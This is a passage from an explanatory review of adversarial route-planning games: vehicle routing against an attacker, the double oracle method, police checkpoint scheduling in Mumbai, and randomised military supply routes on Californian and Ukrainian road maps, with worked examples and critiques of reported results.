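For the larger comparison, Banik and Bopardikar scattered nodes at random over a square and linked them either sparsely, with an average of two to three links per node, or fully, with a link between every pair. The number of stages on an edge was proportional to its length, and every stage had the same cost.

The table gives averages over 100 runs. A cost ratio of 0.88 means the vehicle's expected cost in the game was 88% of the baseline's cost, and a time ratio of 122 means the game took 122 times as long to solve.

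| Nodes | Cost ratio, sparse | Time ratio, sparse | Cost ratio, fully connected | Time ratio, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 122 | 0.87 | 145 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 123 | 0.84 | 174 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 128 | 0.84 | 175 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 143 | 0.84 | 99 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 133 | 0.85 | 257 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 105 | 0.84 | 696 |

With four nodes, sparse and fully connected graphs are nearly the same, since a node can have at most three links. A sparse graph of 14 nodes has 14 to 21 of the 91 possible links, which leaves few ways around an attacked edge, and the saving falls to 4%. On fully connected graphs, the saving stays at about 16%. Extra nodes add many routes there, but most of them are probably too long to be worth taking.

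The thesis reports larger savings, with a cost ratio that rises from 0.83 to 0.92 on sparse graphs and falls from 0.82 to 0.77 on fully connected ones. The time ratios are similar, at 112 to 174 on sparse graphs and 152 to 773 on fully connected ones.

The vehicle also stays on the baseline's route more often when there are few alternatives. In Banik's plots, it takes that route on roughly 65% to 90% of trips on sparse graphs and 40% to 60% on fully connected ones. Both works describe the vehicle as risk-seeking on sparse graphs and risk-averse on dense ones. This is misleading because the vehicle minimises its average cost in every case, and only the number of useful alternatives changes.

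### How much of the saving comes from chance

The cost ratio cannot exceed 1, because always taking the baseline's route is one of the vehicle's possible strategies, and the equilibrium does at least as well as any of them against the worst attack. So only the size of the saving is evidence for the method, and part of that saving does not come from randomising.

In the three-node example, the baseline takes the direct edge, at a cost of 127.8 if the attacker hits it. The fixed route with the lowest worst-case cost, 103.9, uses the two short edges. Choosing between the routes at random lowers the cost to 86.6. Of the total reduction of 41.1, 23.8 comes from a better fixed route and 17.3 from mixing routes. Neither work reports the best fixed route on the larger graphs, so their tables don't show how much of the 4% to 16% saving depends on randomising.

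As with the two roads, the saving also depends on an attacker who can predict the route, and a vehicle that makes a single unannounced trip may not face such an attacker.

### One attack, in a place the vehicle knows

Both works let the attacker strike only one edge. Banik argues that a vehicle that has detected an attack becomes more watchful or changes route, so a further attack would achieve less, and adds that the model could allow several. In the three-node example, more attacks reduce the benefit of mixing. With the 2020 costs, the vehicle pays:

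| Edges attacked | Best fixed route | Best mixture | Trips on the direct edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.9 | 86.6 | 39% |
| 2 | 127.8 | 113.3 | 39% |
| 3 | 127.8 | 127.8 | 100% |

With three attacks, the attacker can hit every edge, so the baseline's costs are exactly right and its route is the best choice.

The route game also assumes that the vehicle knows when it can leave its countermeasure off, because the game counts only the travel cost on edges without an attacker. A drone that doesn't know where the attacker is would have to use the countermeasure on safe edges too.

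The edge game shows how much this can add to the vehicle's cost. At every stage, the vehicle's mixture makes striking and waiting equally good for the attacker. A vehicle that follows the mixture on a six-stage edge therefore has an average cost of 127.8 even if the attacker never strikes, and 67.8 of that comes from the countermeasure. If it follows the same plan on every edge, the cost is 127.8 for the direct edge and 147.8 for the two short edges, wherever the attacker is. The direct edge is then always better, so the baseline again chooses the right route.

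A vehicle could do better by using the countermeasure less on edges where an attack is unlikely, but finding the best balance would require solving the edge and route games together. The reported savings apply most directly to a vehicle that can detect a nearby attacker but doesn't know beforehand which edge the attacker will choose.

### Why the game takes so long to solve

The game takes a long time to solve largely because every route has to be listed. Banik and Bopardikar count 2^(N − 2) routes on a fully connected graph of N nodes whose edges all point one way, so that the vehicle can never return to a node. Four nodes give 4 routes and 6 edges, while 14 nodes give 4,096 routes and 91 edges, or a table of about 373,000 costs. With 20 nodes, the table would have nearly 50 million.

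Solving the game for a single attack doesn't require this list. As in the smuggler's game, the vehicle's expected cost depends only on the share of trips that cross each edge. A linear program can choose those shares with one unknown for each edge and one more for the attacker's best result, so the fully connected graph of 14 nodes needs only 92 unknowns. The time ratios of 100 to 700 are therefore a poor measure of how hard the game itself is. The double oracle is another way to avoid the full list on much larger networks.

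## Finding route strategies for a whole city's roads

The fully connected graphs in the vehicle study have 2^(N − 2) routes for N nodes, or 262,144 for 20 nodes and about 280 trillion for 50. An attacker on the 20-node graph can choose any of 190 edges with one attack, 17,955 pairs of edges with two, and almost 2 billion combinations with five. A table of the cost of every route under every combination of five attacks would have about 500 trillion entries. A city's road network is much larger, with thousands of junctions.

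The flow calculation from the smuggling game avoids this table when there is only one inspector. Stronger attackers are usually handled with the double oracle method, which computes a small part of the table and checks that the rest would not change the solution.

### Adding routes one at a time

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised the method for a robot that has to cross a building without knowing where an opponent has hidden sensors. An oracle is a procedure that finds one player's best response to a given mixed strategy of the other. The double oracle uses one for each player:

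1. Start with a short list of routes and a short list of attacks, such as one of each.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies on these lists. A linear program does this quickly.
3. Find the planner's best response to the attacker's mixture among all routes on the map, and the attacker's best response to the planner's mixture among all possible attacks.
4. If either response improves on the small game, add it to the lists and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

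When the method stops, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game, because the search in step 3 covered every route and every attack and found no improvement. The method always stops, because in the worst case the lists grow to include every route and every attack.

Step 3 also bounds the value of the game. The value is at least the average cost of the planner's best response, because the attacker can guarantee that much by keeping to the current mixture. Similarly, the value is at most the average cost that the attacker's best response causes. A user can stop early once the two bounds are close enough.

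Suppose three separate routes have lengths of 10, 12 and 20, and the attacker can attack one of them, which adds 6. The method starts with the shortest route and an attack on it:

| Round | Routes listed | Attacks listed | Planner's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Limits on the value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | on 10 | always 10 | always on 10 | 12 to 16 | route 12 |
| 2 | 10, 12 | on 10 | always 12 | always on 10 | 12 to 18 | attack on 12 |
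| 3 | 10, 12 | on 10, on 12 | half each | on 10 two times in three | 14 to 14 | nothing |

In the last round, the planner splits trips evenly between the shortest route, of length 10, and a route of length 12. If the attacker targets the shortest route, its effective length rises to 16, and the average trip is 14. If the attacker targets the other route, its effective length rises to 18, and the average is again 14. The third route has length 20 even without an attack, so using it can't lower the average, and the method stops without calculating what an attack there would do. If the third route had length 13 instead, the method would add it to the list. The planner would then take each route on a third of the trips, and the average would fall to about 13.7.

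McMahan and colleagues compared the double oracle method with a single linear program for the whole map. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible sensor positions, the linear program took 56.8 seconds and the double oracle took 1.9. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 positions, the linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory, while the double oracle took 18.3 seconds and needed only 30 rounds. The double oracle never adds a route to its list if the route takes the robot far out of its way.

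The double oracle method is not guaranteed to finish in a manageable number of rounds. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) construct a game in which both players name a number. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is exactly one higher. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. But the best response is never more than one above the highest number listed so far, so that highest number rises by at most one per round. If the numbers can have up to 30 binary digits, the method takes hundreds of millions of rounds on average from a random start. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice even very large games usually need only tens or hundreds of rounds.

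### Dijkstra's algorithm with different lengths

Step 3 can search every route on the map without listing them all. As in the two-road game, the planner's best response is the shortest path when each edge's length is its travel cost plus its expected penalty. This holds even if the attacker tends to hit certain edges together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

In the last round of the example, the attacker hits the shortest route two-thirds of the time and the second-shortest the rest of the time. The adjusted lengths of the three routes are therefore 10 + 4 = 14, 12 + 2 = 14 and 20. The planner can still use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route, with these adjusted lengths in place of the original ones.

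Černý and colleagues show that common extensions still work. A*, a faster relative of Dijkstra's algorithm, guides its search with an underestimate of the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. The underestimate remains valid because penalties only make edges longer. The planner can also rule out some turns or allow for a vehicle's limits, provided the permitted routes still form a flow through a network.

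In the example, the routes of length 10 and 12 both have a cost of 14, but a planner who always drove the shorter one would soon be attacked there every day, raising the cost to 16. Solving the small game in step 2 gives how often to use each route.

### Attacks with different prices

Attacking an edge yields its penalty times the share of trips that cross it. If every attack costs the same, the attacker's best response is to hit the edges with the highest yields, as many as the budget allows. The game can then be solved as one linear program with about two unknowns per edge, however many attacks are possible.

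When attacks on different edges use different amounts of the attacker's budget, choosing which edges to attack becomes the knapsack problem, which is hard in the worst case. Suppose the budget is 10, attacking one edge uses 6 and yields 7, and attacking each of two other edges uses 5 and yields 5. The first edge has the highest yield per unit of budget, but attacking it leaves too little for either of the others, so the attacker gains 7 instead of the 10 available from attacking the other two. If the attacker could attack part of an edge using a proportional part of the budget, choosing edges by yield per unit would be optimal, and the problem would no longer be hard.

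The worst case for the attacker's problem rarely matters on road maps. If either the prices or the penalties are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves the problem exactly by first working out the best choice for every smaller budget. Černý and colleagues used this method for the attacker and A* for the planner, and found route strategies for the Californian and Ukrainian road maps in the next section in seconds or minutes.

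### Police checkpoints in Mumbai

After the terrorist attacks of November 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of inspection checkpoints around the city. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the scheduling of these checkpoints as a game. The roles are reversed here, because the terrorists choose a route from a landing place on the coast to a target, and the police choose which streets to watch. In the model, a checkpoint on the route always stops the terrorists. If they get through, the police lose the value of the target.

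If there is one target, or all targets are equally valuable, the police's best plan is to spread their checkpoints at random over the minimum cut between the coast and the targets. This doesn't work when the targets differ in value, and a natural shortcut can then give very poor results.

In one example, an attacker from the coast can target a railway station worth 1 or a hotel worth 2. Three streets lead from the coast to the station, one road continues to the hotel, and the police have two checkpoints. RANGER, an earlier approximate method, sets how often each street has a checkpoint and adds these frequencies along a route to estimate the chance of stopping the attacker. It assigns checkpoints to each of the three streets on 3/5 of days and to the last road on 1/5, so it estimates that the police stop 4/5 of trips to the hotel and lose 0.40 on average.

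But on 1/15 of days, both checkpoints are on the same route to the hotel, so the second adds nothing. The police actually stop only 11/15 of these trips and lose 0.53. Under the best plan, they watch two of the three streets on two-thirds of days and the last road plus one street on the others, and lose 0.44. If the hotel were worth 100, they would lose about 17 under RANGER's plan, but only 0.67 if they always watched the last road and one random street.

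The problem also appears on real maps. On a 45-node part of Mumbai, RANGER's plans were worse than the best plan in 90% of trials, with an average shortfall of 215. On a 129-node part, they were worse in every trial, with an average shortfall of 250. The average target was worth 500.

Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues therefore wrote RUGGED, a double oracle that finds the best plan exactly. On a map of the southern tip of the city with 252 nodes, the terrorists can choose from at least a trillion routes, and the police can place four checkpoints in about 10 billion ways. Finding either side's best response is NP-hard. The police have to pick the streets that stop as many of the listed routes as possible, weighted by the value of their targets, and two streets may stop the same routes. The terrorists can't use adjusted lengths, because the chance of being caught on a route isn't simply the sum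 of the chances on its streets. RUGGED solves both problems with integer programming, which can be slow. With four checkpoints on the 252-node map, it took about nine and a half hours.

SNARES, which Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) describe in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, handles the whole city, with 9,503 nodes and 20,416 edges. It makes two changes to the method:

- **A better start.** The lists begin with checkpoint plans drawn from the minimum cut around the most valuable target, and with short routes that avoid each plan.
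- **Quick responses.** In each round, SNARES first tries a fast approximate method for each player. It runs the exact one only if the fast one finds no improvement.

For the police, the fast method repeatedly picks the street that stops the most remaining trips, weighted by target value. This always reduces losses by at least 63% as much as the best choice would. For the terrorists, it adapts Dijkstra's algorithm to remember which checkpoint plans a route has already run into, so it doesn't count the same plan twice. SNARES still finds the exact equilibrium, to within a small tolerance, because it stops only after the exact methods fail to find an improvement.

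The quick responses saved the most time. On random networks of 50 nodes, RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. The better start alone reduced this to 77 seconds, and the quick responses alone reduced it to 4.5 seconds. Starting from random checkpoint plans instead raised the time to 435 seconds.

With four checkpoints in southern Mumbai, the running times in seconds were:

| Nodes | RUGGED | SNARES |
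|---|---|---|
| 45 | 33 | 8 |
| 129 | 3,140 | 21 |
| 252 | 34,345 | 31 |

RUGGED's times are the ones published in 2011, so newer hardware may account for some of the gap, but hardly for a factor of 1,100. On the whole city, SNARES took the following times, also in seconds:

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,209 | 7,289 |
| 10 | 27 | 130 |
| 15 | 13 | 101 |

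The game is hardest with a moderate number of checkpoints, because the police then have to weigh the targets against one another. With one checkpoint, they have few options, and with enough checkpoints, they can cut off the targets completely.

Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues (2016), in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, found that even moving the landing places or targets can greatly change the running time, and that a solver may need days for some cases. They propose shrinking the map first. The police choose a set of candidate streets for checkpoints, and the method merges all junctions joined by other streets, since no checkpoint will be placed on those. The plan found on the smaller map guarantees the same level of security on the full map. It is the best plan for the chosen streets, but other streets might allow a better one.

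### Fines and arrests

*Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) models moving patrols as well as fixed checkpoints. It copies the map once for every time step and links each junction to its neighbours in the next copy, so a route through the copies records both where a player goes and when. The paper separates games that are easy to solve from hard ones using the contrast between a speeding driver, who can be fined more than once on the same journey, and a drunk driver, whose journey ends with the arrest.

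Suppose a fugitive crosses two districts and can take a north street or a south street in each. A patrol watches either both north streets or both south streets, with equal probability. Each street is watched half the time, so adding up the risks gives the same total for all four routes. If the patrol only hands out fines, the routes are equally risky, with an average of one fine per trip. But if the patrol makes arrests, a fugitive who stays on one side is caught half the time, while one who changes sides is always caught.

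The fugitive's best strategy is to pick a side at random and stay on it. Choosing at random again in the second district would raise the risk to 75%. A fugitive who gets through the first district on the north side can infer that the patrol is in the south, and should stay north. The best strategy for this game therefore depends on the route so far, so it can't be described by a set of turning probabilities for each junction. With fines, such probabilities are enough, and a linear program finds the equilibrium in polynomial time.

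The main cases compare as follows, with "hard" meaning NP-hard in general:

| Game | Best route against a known mixture | Best attack against a known mixture | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up, attacks cost the same | Shortest path | Highest yields | Linear program |
| Losses add up, attacks cost different amounts | Shortest path | Knapsack, hard | Hard |
| One catch, several checkpoints, equal targets | Hard | Hard | Minimum cut |
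| One catch, several checkpoints, unequal targets | Hard | Hard | No fast method known |

An equilibrium can be easy to find even when the best responses are hard to find, as in the third row. The police only need to know that the minimum cut works against every mixture of routes, so they don't have to work out a response to each one.

Map size is a poor predictor of solving time. Černý, Ling and colleagues modelled poachers in Minnewaska State Park, New York, on a map of 138 nodes. Giving the poachers more time multiplies their possible routes, but beyond a certain point it made some games faster to solve. With the extra time, the poachers could reach a rich animal habitat and went there almost every time, which made the equilibrium simpler. On a small test grid, games also took longer to solve when a delivery lost little value through delay, because the carrier then had more reason to take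 an unpredictable detour.

They also found that equilibria use a tiny fraction of the possible routes, which makes the double oracle practical. On a map of Lower Manhattan, limiting each search for a best response to one second made the method up to about three times faster and barely changed the final size of the lists.

### Approximate and learned solvers

An approximate oracle saves time, but the result then depends on how good the approximation is. *MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for police cars that try to intercept a fugitive before the fugitive reaches an exit from the city. It copies the map for each time step, as in the layered games, and gives each junction in each copy a length of −ln(1 − P), where P is the probability that police are there at that time. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the fugitive's safest route, as it did for the smuggler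 who knew where every checkpoint was.

This step, which Samanta and colleagues call exact, is exact only if interceptions at different points are independent, and they aren't when one patrol plan covers several points. In the two-district example, the formula gives a 75% risk on all four routes, but the true risk is 50% on two of them and 100% on the others. The method for the police repeatedly sends a car to the nearest point on an escape route that it hasn't yet covered, with no guarantee of how close the result is to the best.

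The tests used a map of central Kolkata with 461 nodes and 1,020 edges. In 13 of the 25 cases, the fugitive couldn't reach an exit in time. The other 12 allow a comparison with an exact solver. The framework took 0.3 to 3.2 seconds, while the solver took 2.2 to 15.1, and their results matched in seven cases. In the other five, police using the solver's strategy always caught the fugitive, while police using the framework's strategy did so with a probability of 0.615 to 0.914. Two pairs of cases have identical inputs but different results. In one pair, the probabilities of capture were 0.615 and 1, so a single run may not be reliable.

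Neural networks can replace the oracles when the players see each other move and react at every junction. A network learns a good response by trial and error in a simulator and is then added to the list like any other strategy. This suits games too complicated for an exact oracle, such as a chase in which several police cars track a fugitive's live position.

Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *GraphChase*, a common platform for testing learned solvers of such chases. They found that existing solvers had trouble with larger maps and changed conditions. Researchers had usually trained the solvers on maps where every street takes the same time to drive, and the solvers did worse when streets had realistic travel times.

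The double oracle method also loses its convergence guarantee when its oracle is learned. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), which uses learned responses in simulated cyber defence, points out that the proof of convergence requires exact best responses. If a learned oracle finds no improvement, the players may have reached an equilibrium, or training may have missed a better route. The bounds on the game's value also fail, because a mediocre response makes the opponent's mixed strategy look stronger than it is.

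When the losses from attacked edges add up, a planner can still test a learned mixture of routes. The planner calculates how much traffic the mixture puts on each edge, then uses an exact knapsack solver to find the most damaging attack. The average loss under that attack is the highest any attack can cause, whichever method produced the mixture.

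## Military supply runs on real road maps

An army supplying a forward base has the two-road problem on a much larger scale. A truck can take any of a vast number of routes, and the enemy can attack only a few places along them. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer use the double oracle to solve this game on real road maps, the largest of which has 56,410 nodes. They compare the solution with two fixed routes. The US Office of Naval Research helped them develop the models of the two sides.

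Each attacked edge on the route adds a penalty to the travel cost, 3 for a bridge and 1 for any other edge. The map data come from OpenStreetMap, whose "bridge" label also covers some elevated roads.

The attacker has a budget between 1 and 6, and attacking an edge costs more the closer it is to either end of the trip, as it would if troops guarded the roads around each base. The cheapest edges cost 0.8 each. The edge nearest to an end costs 2.1 more than the whole budget, so the attacker can never attack it. A budget of 1 allows at most one attack, and a budget of 6 allows at most seven.

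The probability of kill, the military term for the chance that an attack destroys the vehicle, is 0.5 on a bridge and 0.2 elsewhere. Throughput is the probability that the vehicle gets through. For one trip, it is the product of a factor of 0.5 for each attack on a bridge and 0.8 for each attack elsewhere. The penalties match these odds well, since three attacks elsewhere leave a survival chance of 0.8³, or 51%, and one attack on a bridge leaves 50%.

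### Three supply runs

Two of the runs are in southern California and belong to a larger logistics model based on US Marine Corps training exercises. One goes from the Miramar air station to Carlsbad, on the coast, through built-up areas joined by a highway with many elevated sections. The other starts inland at Twentynine Palms and crosses a region of small towns linked by exposed highways. The third run goes from Kramatorsk to Niu-York in eastern Ukraine, near the mid-2025 front line.

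| Run | Nodes | Edges | Edges on the fastest route | Bridges among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 10,440 | 28,316 | 54 | 15 |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 56,410 | 158,676 | 370 | 34 |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 5,730 | 18,110 | 155 | 4 |

The program stopped when its upper and lower limits on the value of the game were within 0.1 of each other, a tenth of the penalty for an ordinary attack. With budgets of 1 and 6, solving the game took 1.2 and 2.7 seconds for Niu-York, 2.4 and 8.8 seconds for Miramar, and 20 and 84 seconds for Twentynine Palms. The slowest case needed 140 rounds. Although the code was not optimised, these times are short enough for a supply unit to recompute its plan before every departure.

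### Two fixed routes and a mixture

The first baseline is the fastest route. The second is a cautious fixed route, chosen to reduce the number of attacks on bridges. On the Twentynine Palms run, no cautious route did better than the fastest one. The table gives the results against an attacker with a budget of 6:

| Run | Plan | Attacks on the route | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar | Fastest route | 5 on bridges | 0.5⁵ = 3.1% |
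| Miramar | Cautious route | 3 on bridges, 1 elsewhere | 0.5³ × 0.8 = 10% |
| Miramar | Game solution | varies by trip | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms | Fastest route | 6 on bridges | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% |
| Twentynine Palms | Game solution | varies by trip | 29% |
| Niu-York | Fastest route | 3 on bridges, 2 elsewhere | 0.5³ × 0.8² = 8% |
| Niu-York | Cautious route | 1 on a bridge, 4 elsewhere | 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 20.5% |
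| Niu-York | Game solution | varies by trip | 71% |

The fixed routes do so badly because the attacker can use the whole budget on a single road. Avoiding bridges helps, but the attacker then targets ordinary stretches of road instead. On the Niu-York run, the cautious route and the fastest route each meet five attacks.

Against the mixture, the attacker has to divide the budget among several routes, and most of the attacks miss. On the Niu-York run, 51% of trips meet no attack at all at a budget of 6, and another 15% meet a single attack on a bridge. On the Miramar run, only 14% of trips escape completely, but nearly all the rest meet one bridge attack instead of five. Adding up the penalties gives the comparison in the units that the planner actually minimises:

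| Run | Fastest route | Cautious route | Game solution, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar | 15 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Twentynine Palms | 18 | no better | 6.0 |
| Niu-York | 11 | 7 | 1.6 |

Most of the gain must come from mixing routes, because even a very good fixed route would do worse. If the Niu-York run had a route with no bridges, five attacks on ordinary roads would still reduce its throughput to 0.8⁵, or 33%, less than half of what the mixture achieves.

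These gains are far larger than the 4% to 16% in Banik and Bopardikar's vehicle game, which had a single attack and a baseline that already accounted for it. They also compared total costs, which include the travel that every plan requires. Throughput excludes travel cost and falls very quickly as attacks accumulate on one route.

### Bottlenecks on the road from Twentynine Palms

The Twentynine Palms map is by far the largest, but it gives the planner the least protection because most of its roads are streets inside towns and only a few highways connect one town to the next. This weakness doesn't show in the number of edges per node, which is about 2.8, slightly higher than on the Miramar map.

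The effect shows up in the attacks that a vehicle meets when both sides play their equilibrium strategies:

| Budget | Attacks met | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none on half the trips, one bridge on the other half | 1.5 |
| 2 | one bridge on 99% of trips | 3 |
| 3 | one bridge and one ordinary edge on 98% | 4 |
| 4 | one bridge and two ordinary edges on 99% | 5 |
| 5 | one ordinary edge, plus one bridge on 56% of trips and two or three on the rest | 5.5 |
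| 6 | two bridges on 83% | 6 |

The first two rows would result if every practical route had to cross one of two parallel bridges. An attacker with one attack has to guess which bridge the vehicle will use and is right half the time, while an attacker with two can hit both. The extra attacks at budgets of 3 and 4 would then fall on ordinary stretches that every route shares. Randomising does not help the planner at these places, just as it did not help the smuggler when inspectors stood on every edge.

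Černý, Iyengar and Kroer note that budgets of 5 and 6 give the planner more flexibility than budgets of 2 to 4. Attacks vary more from trip to trip at the higher budgets, but the average penalty keeps rising, so the planner is no safer.

The planner mixes more routes as the attacker's budget grows on the Twentynine Palms and Niu-York runs. The number of routes doesn't grow much on the Miramar run, which Černý, Iyengar and Kroer attribute to the large number of bridges there. The attacker has so many good targets that adding another route makes it hard to avoid an attack.

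### When the planner misjudges the attacker

A supply officer rarely knows how many attacks the enemy can afford. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer therefore tested each plan against attackers with every budget from 1 to 6. These are the throughputs at the two extremes:

| Run | Planned for 1, budget is 1 | Planned for 1, budget is 6 | Planned for 6, budget is 1 | Planned for 6, budget is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
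| Miramar | 90% | 38% | 86% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms | 75% | 26% | 64% | 29% |
| Niu-York | 88% | 42% | 90% | 71% |

Underestimating the attacker is worse than overestimating it on two of the runs. Compared with a plan for the true budget of 6, a plan for a budget of 1 loses 32 points on the Miramar run and 29 on the Niu-York run. Overestimating loses 4 points on the Miramar run and nothing on the Niu-York run. On the Twentynine Palms run, overestimating loses 11 points and underestimating loses 3, probably because a strong attacker can hit the bottlenecks under any plan.

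A planner can be reasonably safe without assuming the strongest attacker. The Miramar plan for an attacker budget of 2 and the Niu-York plan for a budget of 3 both keep throughput at 69% or more against every budget tested. The worst result from misjudging the budget was 16%, when a Twentynine Palms plan for a budget of 3 faced an attacker with a budget of 6. That is still ten times the throughput of the fastest route.

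These figures understate the downside of too much caution, because a plan designed to withstand a strong attacker may use longer roads, and throughput doesn't measure the extra driving.

### Trains, trucks and simpler ways to mix

*Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier model that covers whole supply operations, in which a planner moves goods between depots by train, truck and plane. The attacker cuts a few edges, and any vehicle that tries to cross one is destroyed with its load. The planner fixes all the routes beforehand but can rearrange the loads after seeing where the attacks are. The payoff depends on delivering complete sets of goods, so one item is worth nothing without the others.

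One scenario uses a 17-node map of the area around Mariupol, Donetsk and Rostov-on-Don. Russia is the supplier and Ukraine the attacker, and the planner has one train, one truck and one plane. The table gives the planner's payoff for each combination of expected and actual attacks:

| Attacks expected | 0 actual | 1 actual | 2 actual | 3 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
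| 2 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Preparing for one attack doesn't reduce the payoff when no attack comes. Preparing for three reduces it by about 17% when none comes, but preserves more than half of it when three do, while a plan that ignores the attacker delivers nothing in that case. The Miramar and Niu-York runs show the same pattern, but it is more extreme here because a single cut can break the link between two vehicles that have to meet.

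*Contested Logistics* also tests whether a simple mixture of plans would do as well as the game solution, which *Contested Route Planning* does not. The simple method finds a set of plans that share as few edges as possible and each deliver a minimum amount when there is no attacker, then picks one at random with equal probability. Against an attacker who responds optimally, it reached at most about 70% of the equilibrium payoff in the Mariupol scenario, and less than half in a scenario with trains and trucks in southern England.

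A simple mixture might do better for a lone truck, which has no other vehicle to meet. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 70% throughput on the Miramar run depends on calculating the right probabilities and how much any sensible set of alternative roads would achieve.

The scenario in southern England also shows that a predictable route is not always a bad one. One of the two trains makes the same trip in all four of the planner's equilibrium plans, so the attacker could be certain of destroying it. Yet 39% of the time the attacker leaves it alone and cuts two other lines, because attacking the busier line does more damage. The predictable train makes one long journey to deliver a single load, while the other train starts at a supply depot near the customers and can deliver more in the same time.

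### What the attacker is assumed to know

In the comparison between fixed and mixed plans, the attacker knows the vehicle's exact route under a fixed plan but only the probability of each route under a mixed one. Against a mixed plan, the attacker also has to commit before learning which route the planner drew.

This comparison is fair for regular supply runs, where an enemy can learn a fixed route by watching but can't learn which route will be drawn tomorrow. It is also fair to the fastest route on a first trip, because an attacker can work that route out from a map. It is less fair to the cautious route, because an attacker who has never seen it used would have to guess how the planner chose it. Its real throughput might be well above 10% until the enemy discovered the route.

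As in the two-road example, picking a route at random helps only while the chosen route stays secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same is true when a defender places sensors at random and an intruder then chooses a route past them.

On the Twentynine Palms run, no fixed route that Černý, Iyengar and Kroer considered does better than 1.6%. If an informer tells the attacker which route is drawn each morning, choosing randomly among those routes can't do better either, and the whole gain from 1.6% to 29% disappears.

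An enemy with a drone over the depot is between these cases. Once the truck has turned onto one of two highways, the drone crew knows which highway to attack, and only the truck's remaining route choices protect it. In the model, the attacker can't move after the truck has left, so the figures apply to attacks that take time to prepare, such as an ambush.

### Fewer penalties, but not always more arrivals

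The planner in this game minimises travel cost plus penalties, while the tables show throughput. The two measures agree closely for a fixed route under a known attack but can differ for a mixture.

Suppose trucks face one bridge attack on every trip under one plan, while under another they face none on half their trips and two on the other half. Both plans have an average penalty of 3, but half the trucks get through under the first and 62.5% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) under the second. A second attack on the same truck does less harm than the first because the truck may already be lost. For the same total penalty, a planner who cares only about arrivals should prefer the plan that concentrates the attacks on fewer trips.

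Adding up penalties treats these two plans as equal because the geometric mean of the survival odds is 50% for both. Lin and colleagues explain, in their own setting, that averaging the logarithms of the survival odds and finding the shortest path gives the route with the best geometric mean rather than the best average.

The plans do not always maximise throughput against the attacker budget they were made for. Against a budget of 6 on the Miramar run, the plan for a budget of 2 has a throughput of 72%, while the plan for a budget of 6 has 70%. The Niu-York plan for a budget of 5 reaches 80% against a budget of 6, compared with 71% for the plan for a budget of 6.

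The attacker isn't minimising throughput either. The Miramar plan for a budget of 6 has a throughput of 57% against an attacker with a budget of 3, and 70% against one with a budget of 6. The stronger attacker can carry out any attack the weaker one can, even though each attack uses more budget as the total budget rises. If the stronger attacker wanted to destroy as many trucks as possible, copying the weaker attack would hold throughput to 57% or less.

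The probabilities of each kind of attack give the same figure. If 14% of trips meet no attack and 86% meet one bridge attack, the throughput is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 57%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the Twentynine Palms run, compared with a reported 29%, and 75% for the Niu-York run, compared with a reported 71%. The 70% for Miramar is therefore probably too high, and 57% is safer to quote. It is still more than five times the throughput of the cautious route.

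A low average penalty does limit the expected losses. Each unit of penalty cuts a truck's chance of survival by about a fifth, and for a given average penalty, at least as many trucks survive on average when the penalty varies between trips as when it is the same on every trip. An attacker with a budget of 6 cannot raise the average penalty on the Miramar run much above 2.7, so at least about 54% of the trucks should get through.

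A planner could also maximize throughput directly, but finding the best single route is then NP-hard, as Lin and colleagues prove for an intruder passing hidden sensors. They use the shortest path with averaged logarithms only to suggest routes, then score each route by its true average chance of success. On networks small enough to solve exactly, the defender's payoff was on average within 0.5% of the exact solution. Supply planners could use the same two steps and still have the fast route search that makes these large maps manageable.

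### Simulated attacks

These tests use real roads, but the attacks, prices and odds of survival are assumptions. The ratio between the plans' throughputs depends heavily on those odds. If an attack on a bridge destroyed a truck only one time in five, and the attacks on the Miramar run stayed the same, the fastest route would have a throughput of 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the mixture 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.8, or 83%. The mixture would still be better, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 18.

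The gap also shrinks when the attacker is weak. With a budget of 1, the attacker can attack only once, so a fixed route with a bridge that can be attacked within that budget has a throughput of 50%. The mixtures reach 90% on the Miramar run, 75% on the Twentynine Palms run and 88% on the Niu-York run.

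## Convoys and delivery drones when the players do not reason perfectly

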